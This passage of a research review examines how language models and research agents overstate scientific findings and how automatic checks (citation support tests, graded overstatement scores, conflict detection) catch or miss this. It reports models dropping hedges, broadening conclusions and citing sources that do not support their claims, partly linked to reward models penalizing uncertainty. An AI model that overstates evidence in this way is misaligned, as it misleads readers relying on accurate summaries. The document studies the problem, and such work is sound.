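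Opening more pages doesn't guarantee a better report. Opus 5.5 opened 0.9% of the documents it cited, fewer than Sonnet, but smoothed somewhat less. QUEST opened 74%, yet more than half of its conclusions scored 3 or more. However, QUEST doesn't receive the pages themselves. It specifies a subject, and another model reads the page and returns an extract on it, which could easily leave out a finding outside that subject. When the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet the full documents, smoothing fell only modestly without added instructions to match conclusions to the evidence.

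SmoothScore looks only at documents that the report cites, so if the report on the five drug trials cited only the two successful ones, SmoothScore might not detect a problem. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent can end up with such a selection without ignoring anything it has read. The agent finds a supporting document early, searches for similar ones, opens more supporting results and stops before it reaches any opposing evidence.

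To test how much the order of search results matters, researchers used 200 questions from medical systematic reviews and 3,169 relevant studies. They ranked the same studies in two ways, once with supporting evidence first and once with opposing evidence first. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo3 7B, each searched for four rounds. Each study had a score between −1 and 1 for which side it supported and how strongly. The average score of the studies the models opened differed by about 0.24 between the two rankings.

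That is an eighth of the scale. The experiment measured what the models read, not what they would have concluded from it, and no real search engine sorts studies so neatly by their results. A smaller effect could still occur whenever favorable studies are easier to find than unfavorable ones.

### Comparing agents with expert reviews

Researchers can use systematic reviews to test agents on the whole task, from searching to concluding, because experts have already weighed the evidence. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) created questions from more than 9,000 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They blocked the agents from finding those reviews, then split each agent's conclusion into single facts and compared these with the corresponding review.

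The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 on a scale where 1 means the review supports everything the agent wrote and the agent covered everything in the review's conclusions. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence, which could find the reviews, scored between 0.361 and 0.522 and sometimes contradicted the reviews. These scores don't show how much of the problem is overstatement, because an agent also loses points for leaving out a finding or adding a true one that the review doesn't mention.

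In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had used, so the models didn't have to search for them. They asked 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome higher or lower than the alternative did. The models could also answer that there was no difference, that the effect was uncertain or that there wasn't enough data. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions.

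The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they often chose a more definite answer. This is the clearest evidence that models can understate uncertainty even when they are given the right studies. However, all 24 models are now old, and they often had less information than the reviewers. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies. For the rest, the models were given just the abstract, which may not mention the design flaws that made the reviewers doubt the result.

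## Where the overstatement comes from

The researchers dropped some of the limits on the dulaglutide finding in their own conclusion, and LLaMA dropped more in its summary. The researchers' omissions came before any model processed the text, so the two sets of omissions need different explanations.

Researchers have proposed causes for both stages, but few have tested them on summaries of studies. Most of the experiments use quiz questions. A hedge in a quiz answer describes how sure the model is of its own answer, whereas a hedge in a summary should describe how sure the study's researchers were.

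### Abstracts that are stronger than the article

Paywalls and copyright often block models' access to full articles, so a model may have only a study's abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether abstracts give a misleading impression of certainty. He gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the full texts of up to 5,000 articles from each of eight MDPI journals. For each article, the model identified the main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,100 articles received all three ratings.

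In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The conclusions had the highest in some journals and the abstract did in others, such as *Healthcare* and *Molecules*. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. But only 193 humanities articles had all three ratings, so a real difference there could have gone unnoticed.

Grawitch described the abstract as one of the most cautious parts of a paper, which seems to conflict with this result. Both could be right if researchers interpret their findings more broadly in the discussion but state the main result more carefully there than in the abstract.

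Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, arguing that what matters is how a model interprets the wording it passes on to users. That argument would be more convincing if the model had also written summaries, but it only rated sections, given the whole article. The ratings are therefore observational evidence that abstracts in some fields sound more confident than discussions. It is conjecture that this difference leads to overconfident answers, though it is plausible for research agents, which often cite papers they haven't opened.

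Most of the overstatement that researchers have measured in single texts came from the models rather than the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee, like Belem and colleagues, mostly compared the models' output with the text the models had received, so anything the abstract had already overstated was part of the baseline and didn't count towards the increases they found.

### Habits that models could learn from scientists

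Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization bias in science*, argue that researchers often generalize their results automatically, without meaning to and without enough evidence. They support this with earlier findings from across the cognitive sciences.

A language model learns by predicting text, and its training text presumably includes many scientific papers, so it could pick up scientists' habit of generalizing their conclusions. It would have plenty of examples, since most of the abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee took from multidisciplinary journals already had a generalized conclusion. But this is also conjecture, because models and scientists could share the habit without the models having learned it from scientists.

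The counts for medical abstracts also don't fit the idea well. A model that imitated those abstracts would write generalized conclusions about as often as their authors did. Claude 2 came close to that, but LLaMA 3.3 wrote them more than four times as often. LLaMA may have been imitating other kinds of writing, such as health websites or science news. But the developers probably trained both models on much of the same published research, so it's hard to explain such a large gap by what scientists write.

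### Does training reward confident answers?

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

If raters tend to choose answers that sound sure, a model could learn to leave out hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as a possible cause of overgeneralization, but they did not test it. The bias would have to pass from the raters to the reward model and then to the model that people use.

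The evidence about raters is mixed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters were less likely to judge that an answer contained errors if it was more assertive. The paper leaves open whether assertive answers were better or whether good answers seemed more assertive.

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined the human choices behind an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Phrases that stress certainty were also slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72%, against 2.95%). The raters had a small bias against doubt but no bias toward emphatic certainty. This matters for summaries because a model that drops a hedge usually produces a plain statement rather than an emphatic one, as Gemini did when it changed "may be" to "is".

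A newer analysis, *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then measured how closely the labels matched the votes. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, making more confident statements scored 0.10 and admitting uncertainty or limitations scored −0.05. Both scores are small, and structured formatting had a stronger relation to the votes, at 0.17.

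Findeis and colleagues warn that these are only correlations. Answers that the labelling model rated as more factually correct scored 0.11, almost the same as confident ones. If the confident answers were also more often correct, voters may have been rewarding accuracy.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a bias against hedges in model judges, but not in people who judged a sample of 100 answers. The sample was too small to detect a bias as slight as the one in the older rating data. The people also had a reference answer to compare with, so they did not need to treat confidence as a clue. A rater who compares two summaries without opening the study has no such reference, so a summary with "reduces" may look more useful than one with "may reduce".

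Experiments on reward models give clearer results. *Relying on the Unreliable* gave one such model questions about capital cities, with responses that stopped before the answer. The model scored plain openings 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested that reward model and tested four newer ones, all close to the top of a standard ranking. They used questions on general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. Each answer came in two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

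A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it is hedged, since the hedge at least warns the reader. All five reward models tested scored the direct version higher significantly more often. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the rate at which the models scored it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The answer itself stayed the same, so the wording must have caused the drop.

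This is the best experimental evidence for the preference-training explanation, but it covers only the middle step. Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with checkable answers, and they did not test whether models trained with these reward models inherit the bias. The hedge they tested also expressed the model's own doubt. A reward model might score "the study suggests" differently, since a reader could see it as accurate reporting.

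The main evidence on the last step, preference training, is old. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared three models from the GPT-3 family: one that had only learned to predict text, one that developers had also trained on example answers, and one that had gone through preference training. The first two used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the third did the opposite. LLaMA 2's basic and chat versions differed in the same way. However, these were finished products that may have differed in other ways, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference training.

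Preference training also doesn't always lead to overstatement. In the news-style rewrites that Belem and colleagues tested, the full GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it. OpenAI has long used preference training, so either its raters and reward models now score hedges differently or some other part of the training offsets the bias.

### How consistently models use hedging words

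A model might also change a hedge because it doesn't use words such as "perhaps" and "probably" for distinct levels of confidence. People disagree about what these words mean, so a model could use them in its own way and still be consistent. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

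They estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question again several times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the first:

- confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers)
- confidence for a hedge = the average over all the sentences that contain it

Suppose a model writes that a bridge "perhaps" opened in 1931, and 8 of 10 new answers give the same year. Its confidence in that sentence is then 0.8. If "perhaps" has a stable meaning for the model, its average confidence in sentences that use the word should be close to its confidence the next time it uses it.

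The averages predicted this fairly well within one set of questions, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied an average from one set of questions to another, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, they rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The level of confidence that went with the same word varied with the subject and difficulty of the questions.

For most models, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. Most models seemed to rank hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that agreement came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B.

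A hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Ranking answers by their wording would put a random right answer above a random wrong one only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges match their accuracy poorly unless someone prompts or trains them to do better.

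All three studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers. A model can keep a radiologist's "may" by copying the word, without estimating its own confidence. An experiment in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) is closer to restating a source, because the uncertainty came from outside the model.

Researchers gave nine models 100 simulated predictions of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer. The models had to describe the probability with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and choose another phrase for how uncertain the prediction was. The researchers checked whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. The models usually gave the same phrase when asked again, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty.

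In another version, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues supplied the relevant statistics so the models didn't have to work them out. This didn't solve the problem, which suggests the models had trouble choosing the words as well as reading the numbers.

The uncertainty task may have been harsher than it looks. For a probability near one half, the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the most certain about 1.6. A person could reasonably call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalized models that left some phrases unused. Most of the models were also small, although one was GPT-5.4.

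A model that treats "could", "may" and "probably" as interchangeable can change a claim's certainty when it rewords a sentence, but it should weaken claims about as often as it strengthens them. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama came close to this balance on the scientific sentences. Imprecise hedging doesn't explain why other models mostly raised certainty. Something else must have pushed them in that direction, such as preference training or a request for news style.

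### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If researchers use models to write their papers and the models remove hedges, later models will learn from more confident text. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports a decline in hedging that is consistent with models removing hedges from papers. It compares papers from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the abstracts, the frequency of ten common hedges, including "may", "might" and "suggest", fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words.

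The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so hedges fell from about one for every three abstracts to one for every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

Jang and colleagues consider this difference a sign that models are responsible. They argue that if researchers had become more assertive, assertive words would have become more common too. The pattern does resemble the older rating data, where people disliked hedges but did not prefer emphatic wording. But several words on the assertive list, such as "achieve", "outperform" and "show", are standard ways to report a result in this field, so their frequency may be a poor measure of how confident the writers were.

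The study can't show that models caused the fall, because it compares two periods without identifying which authors used a model. Hedging may already have been declining. Yao and colleagues, whom Thelwall cites, counted hedges in 2,652 *Science* articles and found that they became less common between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Machine-learning research also changed a lot after 2022, and Jang and colleagues did not adjust for topic. When they checked the conferences separately, hedges had fallen at both NeurIPS (31.1%) and ICLR (20.7%), so the mix of conferences doesn't explain the result.

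The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. The paper cites an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Suppose that share applied to the whole later period and the other abstracts kept the old rate of hedging. Even if the modified abstracts had contained no hedges, the average would have fallen only to 1.46, roughly the level Jang and colleagues observed.

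Models rarely remove every hedge, so they probably didn't cause the whole fall directly. They could have caused more of it if researchers used them much more at these conferences or in 2025, or began to imitate their style. The second part of the idea, that newer models overstate more because they learned from these abstracts, is still conjecture.

### Telling the causes apart

These causes could all affect the same sentence. Suppose researchers write in their discussion that a treatment may have helped some patients, but their abstract states that it helped. A research agent that reads only the abstract never sees the "may". If the abstract keeps a hedge, the model may replace it with more confident wording because it doesn't reliably distinguish the two, and preference training could make an unhedged statement even more likely. A request for news style or a question that favors one side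 would further increase the chance of overstatement.

To separate these causes, researchers could make three versions of one model that has only learned to predict text. They would train all three on the same example answers and give the first no further training. The second would then get preference training with an ordinary reward model. The third would get the same preference training, but with a reward model that no longer penalizes hedges.

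Fein and colleagues have shown how to build something close to that last reward model. They found a direction in a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, while the models' average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

Each version would summarize the same studies, once from the abstract and once from the full article. The researchers would also edit some of the source texts so that the same finding appeared with and without a hedge. They could then compare each summary with the text the model was given and with the full study.

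| Proposed cause | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Abstracts are stronger than articles | Summaries of abstracts go further beyond the full study than summaries of articles do, in all three versions |
| Models learned to generalize from published text | All three versions broaden findings, including the one without preference training |
| Preference training penalizes hedges | The second version drops more hedges than the first and third |
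| Models use hedges imprecisely | All three versions change certainty, about as often down as up |

The example answers would need careful checking, because a model could learn to overstate from them too. The experiment also wouldn't test whether overstatement feeds back into the literature. For that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on papers from before and after 2022, matched by topic.

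Liu and Cohan tested only models that had gone through preference training, and they left the comparison with models trained only on example answers for later work. Until someone makes that comparison on summaries, the case that preference training contributes to overstatement depends mainly on how reward models score quiz answers.

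## Automatic checks and what each one misses

A group that publishes hundreds of model-written summaries can't check every claim by hand, so developers have built programs to do it. These programs answer different questions, and a claim that passes one check may fail another. In order of difficulty, the questions are:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it on the subject of the claim?
3. Does it support the claim?
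4. Does it support the claim at this strength?
5. Does the rest of the evidence agree?

Suppose a report includes LLaMA's sentence calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes, and links it to the trial. For each question, the table shows the correct answer for this sentence and a different error the question would catch.

| Question | The dulaglutide sentence | An error the question catches |
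| --- | --- | --- |
| Exists? | Passes; the link opens the trial | An invented paper |
| On the subject? | Passes; same drug, same age group | A link to a paper about something else |
| Supports the claim? | Probably passes; the drug beat placebo, and its safety profile matched the one in adults | "Poetry boosts memory by 27%", cited to a study that didn't measure memory |
| At this strength? | Fails; the trial had 154 patients, lasted 26 weeks and compared the drug only with placebo | "Is" where the source has "may be" |
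| Rest of the evidence? | Depends on what other studies found | "The drug works", based on two trials out of five |

The fourth question is the first to catch the overstatement. Of the five tools described below, three stop at the third.

### Working links to relevant pages

In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), three open models searched the biomedical literature and answered questions that researchers haven't settled. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7%) pointed to a paper or trial that didn't exist. The check's first count of invented sources was more than ten times as high, because the program counted papers as missing when the databases temporarily refused its requests.

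A real citation can still point to the wrong paper. One model wrote that a Covid vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease, which was roughly correct, but the article it cited was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A check that the article exists would pass this citation, but a check that its subject matches the claim should catch the error.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC applied the first three questions to reports by 14 models. Their program extracts each cited sentence and opens the link. A model judge then decides whether the page is on the same topic and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. The table shows seven of the models.

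| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77% of the citations passed the fact check.

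The relevance scores are less informative than they seem because the judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page, or under 800 words. For a journal article, that is little more than the abstract and the start of the introduction.

The fact-check scores may be too low. The program checks each sentence against each of its citations separately, so a sentence that cites a different study for each half could fail both checks. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation wasn't meant to cover. The scores may also be too high, because the judge passes facts that are "supported or consistent" with the page, and an overstated claim is often consistent with its source.

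The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. The models' success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, all fit a set of 30 questions, and several are impossible with 130.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
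| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to combine accurately, but the scoring could also explain part of the drop. A model that has found more pages can attach more citations to each sentence, and each citation has to support the sentence on its own. The first row could also rest on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. Singha Roy and colleagues, who graded whole conclusions instead of single citations, found almost no relationship within a system between the number of documents cited and the amount of smoothing.

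### How a yes-or-no support check works

A support check usually has three steps. A model splits the text into short claims with one fact in each. A program fetches the cited page. A model judge then reads the claim and the page and decides whether the second supports the first.

An overstated claim can pass because the judge finds a passage that supports its main point and nothing that contradicts the rest. Researchers rarely write that their results don't apply to other patients or later years. The dulaglutide trial lasted 26 weeks, for example, but nothing in its report contradicts a claim that the drug works for longer.

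Splitting the text into claims can make an accurate sentence look broader than it is. If a report correctly states that dulaglutide lowered blood sugar over 26 weeks in youths, the extracted claim may be only that it lowered blood sugar. Splitting can also hide an overstatement, because if the extracted claims leave out the overstated part of a sentence, the judge never checks it.

The largest recent support check is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). They ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. The model Grok 4.1 Fast split these into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. The study is the source of the widely reported figure that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support, which Petrova (2026) covered on 2 November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in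 Google's AI search summaries*.

| Label | Meaning | Share | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | The pages support the claim directly | 84.6% | Consistent |
| Vague | They support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% | Consistent |
| Ambiguous | Different passages conflict | 1.4% | Inconsistent |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Inconsistent |
| Omitted | No page supports the claim | 7.0% | Inconsistent |

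The last three rows add up to the reported 11%, but the second row, which covers vague claims, also includes some overstatement. In the paper's example of a vague claim, an overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave no end time for 2026, and the one that mentioned 10:30 was describing the 2025 ceremony. The claim still counted as consistent. Counting vague claims as inconsistent would raise the rate from 11.0% to 15.4%.

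None of the five labels covers claims broader than their source. "Vague" is for claims more specific than the source. If an overview dropped the age group from a medical finding, no label would fit, and the judge could easily choose "clear".

The 11% figure could also be too high because the program couldn't read social media and video pages, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone made up almost 13% of the citations. If an overview took a claim from a YouTube video, the study probably labelled the claim "omitted". The 4.1% of claims that were ambiguous or incorrect are firmer evidence of a problem, because the judge found text that conflicted with them.

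The searches also limit what the figure can show. More than half of the overviews were about sports or entertainment, and only 74 were about health. WashU (2026), the summary from the researchers' university, mentions that the searches were on trending topics, but Petrova's headline refers to factual claims in Google's AI search summaries in general.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sources was largely unrelated to whether the claims matched them. On average, overviews cited more credible websites than the ordinary first page of results did, so choosing better sources wouldn't be enough to fix the unsupported claims.

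Another audit of AI Overviews found much more often that the linked pages didn't fully support the answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the startup Oumi tested 4,326 searches for the *New York Times* in October and again in February, after Google had upgraded the model. Correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

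The 56% and the 11% don't contradict each other. Oumi counted correct answers that lacked full support, while Xu and colleagues counted individual claims and accepted vague support. Oumi also used deliberately difficult questions, and Google disputes the study. Still, Oumi's result shows that an answer can be true even when its citations don't support it, so checking whether a claim is true can't replace checking it against its source.

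### Why "partly" matters most

The accurate verdict on an overstated claim is usually "partly supported". A check that allows only "yes" or "no" has to count the claim as either supported or unsupported.

In Jeong's study, the model GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract for each of 4,649 citations to real papers and trials and judged whether they supported the claim, with "partly" as a separate answer. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged a slightly larger set of the same citations.

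| Verdict | GLM-5.1 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the claim | 37.4% | About 61% |
| Partly supports it | 46.7% | 28.1% |
| Does not support it | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The headline result is the 15.9% that Jeong calls "wrong-paper" citations. The partly supported group is three times as large and more likely to contain overstatement. The two judges' figures also differ by almost 19 percentage points on "partly", compared with about five on "does not support".

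Jeong had 25 of the cases rated "partly" supported judged again under a strict yes-or-no rule, which counted support from the wrong population, support in the wrong direction and loosely related findings as no support. Ten of the 25 changed to "no". Using a finding about one population to support a claim about another is a typical overgeneralization, and the "partly" verdict had kept such cases out of the error count.

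Jeong estimates that adding the partial cases that fail the strict test would raise the error rate to about 25%. This estimate appears to be based on the partial cases Opus found, which were fewer than GLM's. If 40% of GLM's partial cases also failed, the rate would be about 35%. A sample of 25 is too small to choose between these estimates.

A claim can be partly supported without being an overstatement. The sentence may cite two papers for two different facts, or the missing support may be in the full article, which the judges didn't read in the main test. When Jeong repeated the check with full texts for 149 citations, 16.1% still didn't support their claims, so reading only abstracts probably doesn't explain the headline rate. That comparison doesn't show how many "partly" verdicts would have changed.

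Jeong also had a model write reference answers to some of the questions. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers existed, but about 74% of them didn't support the claims they were cited for. Grading other models against those answers, with the citations treated as correct, would have built the errors into the test.

Partly supported claims are a good place for someone checking a report to spend time, because the writer can often keep them by restoring the missing condition. The writer usually has to remove an unsupported claim or find a new source for it.

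### Scoring how far a claim goes

A graded check scores how far a claim goes beyond its evidence instead of giving a yes or no. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for machine-learning papers. It compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper, and scores each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

To create training data, they took 872 papers submitted to two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, that publish their peer reviews. They kept only papers to which every reviewer had given the same overall score. A panel of eight open models then did three things:

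- picked out the authors' own claims, 10,641 in all
- found the sentences, tables and figures in the paper that bore on each claim
- scored each claim against this evidence, first without the peer reviews and then with each review added

The reviews were included for their expert criticism, since a reviewer may have pointed out that an experiment was too small for the conclusion. They changed the scores only slightly. The average rose by 0.028, with 51.0% of scores going up and 32.6% going down. The models agreed with each other somewhat more once they had the reviews.

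James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the panel's average score. The best was a version of Qwen3-VL 8B. Its scores correlated with the panel's at 0.649, up from 0.428 before training, and typically missed the panel's average by 0.153. The difference between scores of 0.3 and 0.4 for two individual claims therefore means little, but scores of 0.1 and 0.8 probably mean the panel would rate the claims differently.

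To show how the score works, James and colleagues wrote several versions of one claim and kept the evidence the same. The claim was about how embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences, move during training.

| What the claim asserts | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Observations suggest that movement toward the origin is one of several processes at work | 0.1 |
| The embeddings move toward the origin, and more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
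| The movement is "consistent" and clarifies under-represented regions | 0.6 |
| The researchers "formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

A yes-or-no check would probably pass the first two claims and reject the last, since the paper contains experiments but no formal proof. It might pass or reject the third, because the evidence shows an inward trend but doesn't show that the trend is consistent or that it clarifies those regions.

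The second score is less reassuring. The claim leaves out the conditions under which the changes occur, and the model scored this as only a minor exaggeration, even though it mentioned the omission in its explanation. Missing conditions were also the main problem with the dulaglutide sentence, so a tool like this might give that sentence a low score too. This is only one example, but a bold verb may raise the score more than a missing condition does.

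The example also can't show whether the score would fall if the evidence became stronger, because the evidence stayed the same. A model that had learned only to spot words such as "prove" would produce much the same ranking. Ruling this out would require a test that keeps the wording fixed and changes the experiments behind it.

Two human raters with PhD-level training scored 30 claims, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62. That is encouraging for such a subjective task, but 30 claims is a small sample. RIGOURATE also compares researchers' claims with their own papers, all on machine learning, while readers of model summaries most need a check on the summary itself. One could replace the researchers' claim with a sentence from the summary, but James and colleagues didn't test this.

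The pairwise measure that Belem and colleagues used also grades the strength of a claim, but only its certainty, not its scope. James and colleagues recommend having a person look more closely when a score is high, which seems right for all of these tools.

### Looking for evidence on the other side

Answering the fifth question requires more than one document. Many support checks treat all the cited documents as one large source, so a claim passes if any of them supports it. The claim that a drug works would pass such a check even if only two of the five cited trials were successful.

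*ConflictScore* compares the claim with each document separately. A model judge labels every document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The program then calculates two figures:

- conflict count = claims with at least one document on each side ÷ all claims
- conflict ratio = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents), averaged over all claims

In the drug example, the claim counts as conflicted and its ratio is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. If only one of the five trials had failed, the claim would still count as conflicted, but the ratio would be 0.2. Lower is better on both measures.

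A writer can lower the score by acknowledging the disagreement, because a document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. Suppose some documents recommend vaccination and others list exceptions, such as severe allergies. The claim "everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with the documents that list exceptions, but every document supports at least part of "most people should, with exceptions for severe allergies," and none conflicts with it.

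This rule works well for balanced claims but hides overstatement of a single study. The dulaglutide sentence has partial support from its trial, and no document contradicts it, so both its figures would be zero.

On a test set of 2,293 claims with known answers, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the ones it flagged were real. But most conflicts in the set were obvious. Many came from passages researchers had altered to include a false fact, such as a wrong founding year for a university. A limitation in one paper that weakens a claim in another is much harder to spot, and the test doesn't measure whether the method can find one.

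The method also gives every document equal weight, so a conspiracy website can cancel out a careful review. In one test, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling gum but not chewing it. After the tool flagged a conflict, the model counted the sources that called chewing illegal and changed to the wrong answer. But across four models, this feedback corrected 37 to 74% of the wrong answers with detected conflicts and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong.

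Splitting sentences into claims can also give a fair report a bad score for describing both sides. A balanced sentence such as "one trial found a benefit, but another did not" may become two claims, each contradicted by a document. Checking every claim against every document is also slow, and took about six hours on the test set with a small model. Giving the judge all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictions in long texts.

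SmoothScore also searches the cited documents for conditions that the claim leaves out, so it catches more kinds of overstatement. Neither tool can find a contrary study that it wasn't given.

### Asking a model whether a claim is true

The quickest automatic check is to ask a chatbot whether a claim is true, without giving it the source. *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access papers in marketing and management journals. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each hypothesis was true or false, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the original paper's finding.

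In 2025, GPT-5 mini's answers were correct 80% of the time overall, but only 16.4% of the time for hypotheses that the research had not supported. The year before, GPT-3.5 scored 76.5% overall and 13.6% on the unsupported hypotheses.

A program that answered "true" every time would have scored at least 76%, so the model's 80% is less impressive than it sounds. This is because the two figures for 2025 mean that at most about 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported, even if the model was right about every supported one. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance by assuming that a guess is right half the time, which gives 60%. The model would look worse if they compared it with the always-true program instead.

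A model that nearly always answers "true" can't catch an overstated claim, which tends to resemble a successful finding. Asking again doesn't help much either, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer. GPT-5 mini gave ten correct answers for 72.9% of the hypotheses and ten wrong ones for 13.9%.

The model did worst on hypotheses that an effect depends on some condition, averaging 7.35 correct answers out of ten. It did best on hypotheses about how one thing leads to another through an intermediate step (9.29). Models may have particular trouble with conditions, which would matter a lot for judging scope. The lower score could also mean that more of the conditional hypotheses were unsupported, so answering "true" was wrong more often.

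Cicek and colleagues point out that an unsupported hypothesis isn't necessarily false, because a study can miss a real effect. Some of the model's "wrong" answers may therefore be right about the world. That is another reason to give the model the source when using it to check a restatement.

### How far people agree with the judges

All five tools depend on model judges, and the human checks on those judges are mostly small.

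| Tool | What people checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Onweller and colleagues | 50 to 100 verdicts, while adjusting the judge | No agreement rate given |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 verdicts, 20 for each label | Same label on 98 |
| Jeong | A preliminary set, checked by non-experts | Agreement beyond chance of 0.29 and 0.51 |
| James and colleagues | 30 claims, two raters | Alpha of 0.62 |
| *ConflictScore* | 50 of the tool's apparent errors | 28 were errors in the test set's own labels |

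The best result is 98 out of 100, but both mistakes overstated the support for the claim. One was among the 20 "clear" verdicts. The study gave that label to 82,933 claims, so even a low error rate there would affect thousands of them. Human reviewers also found that the claim extractor had missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, so the judge never checked them.

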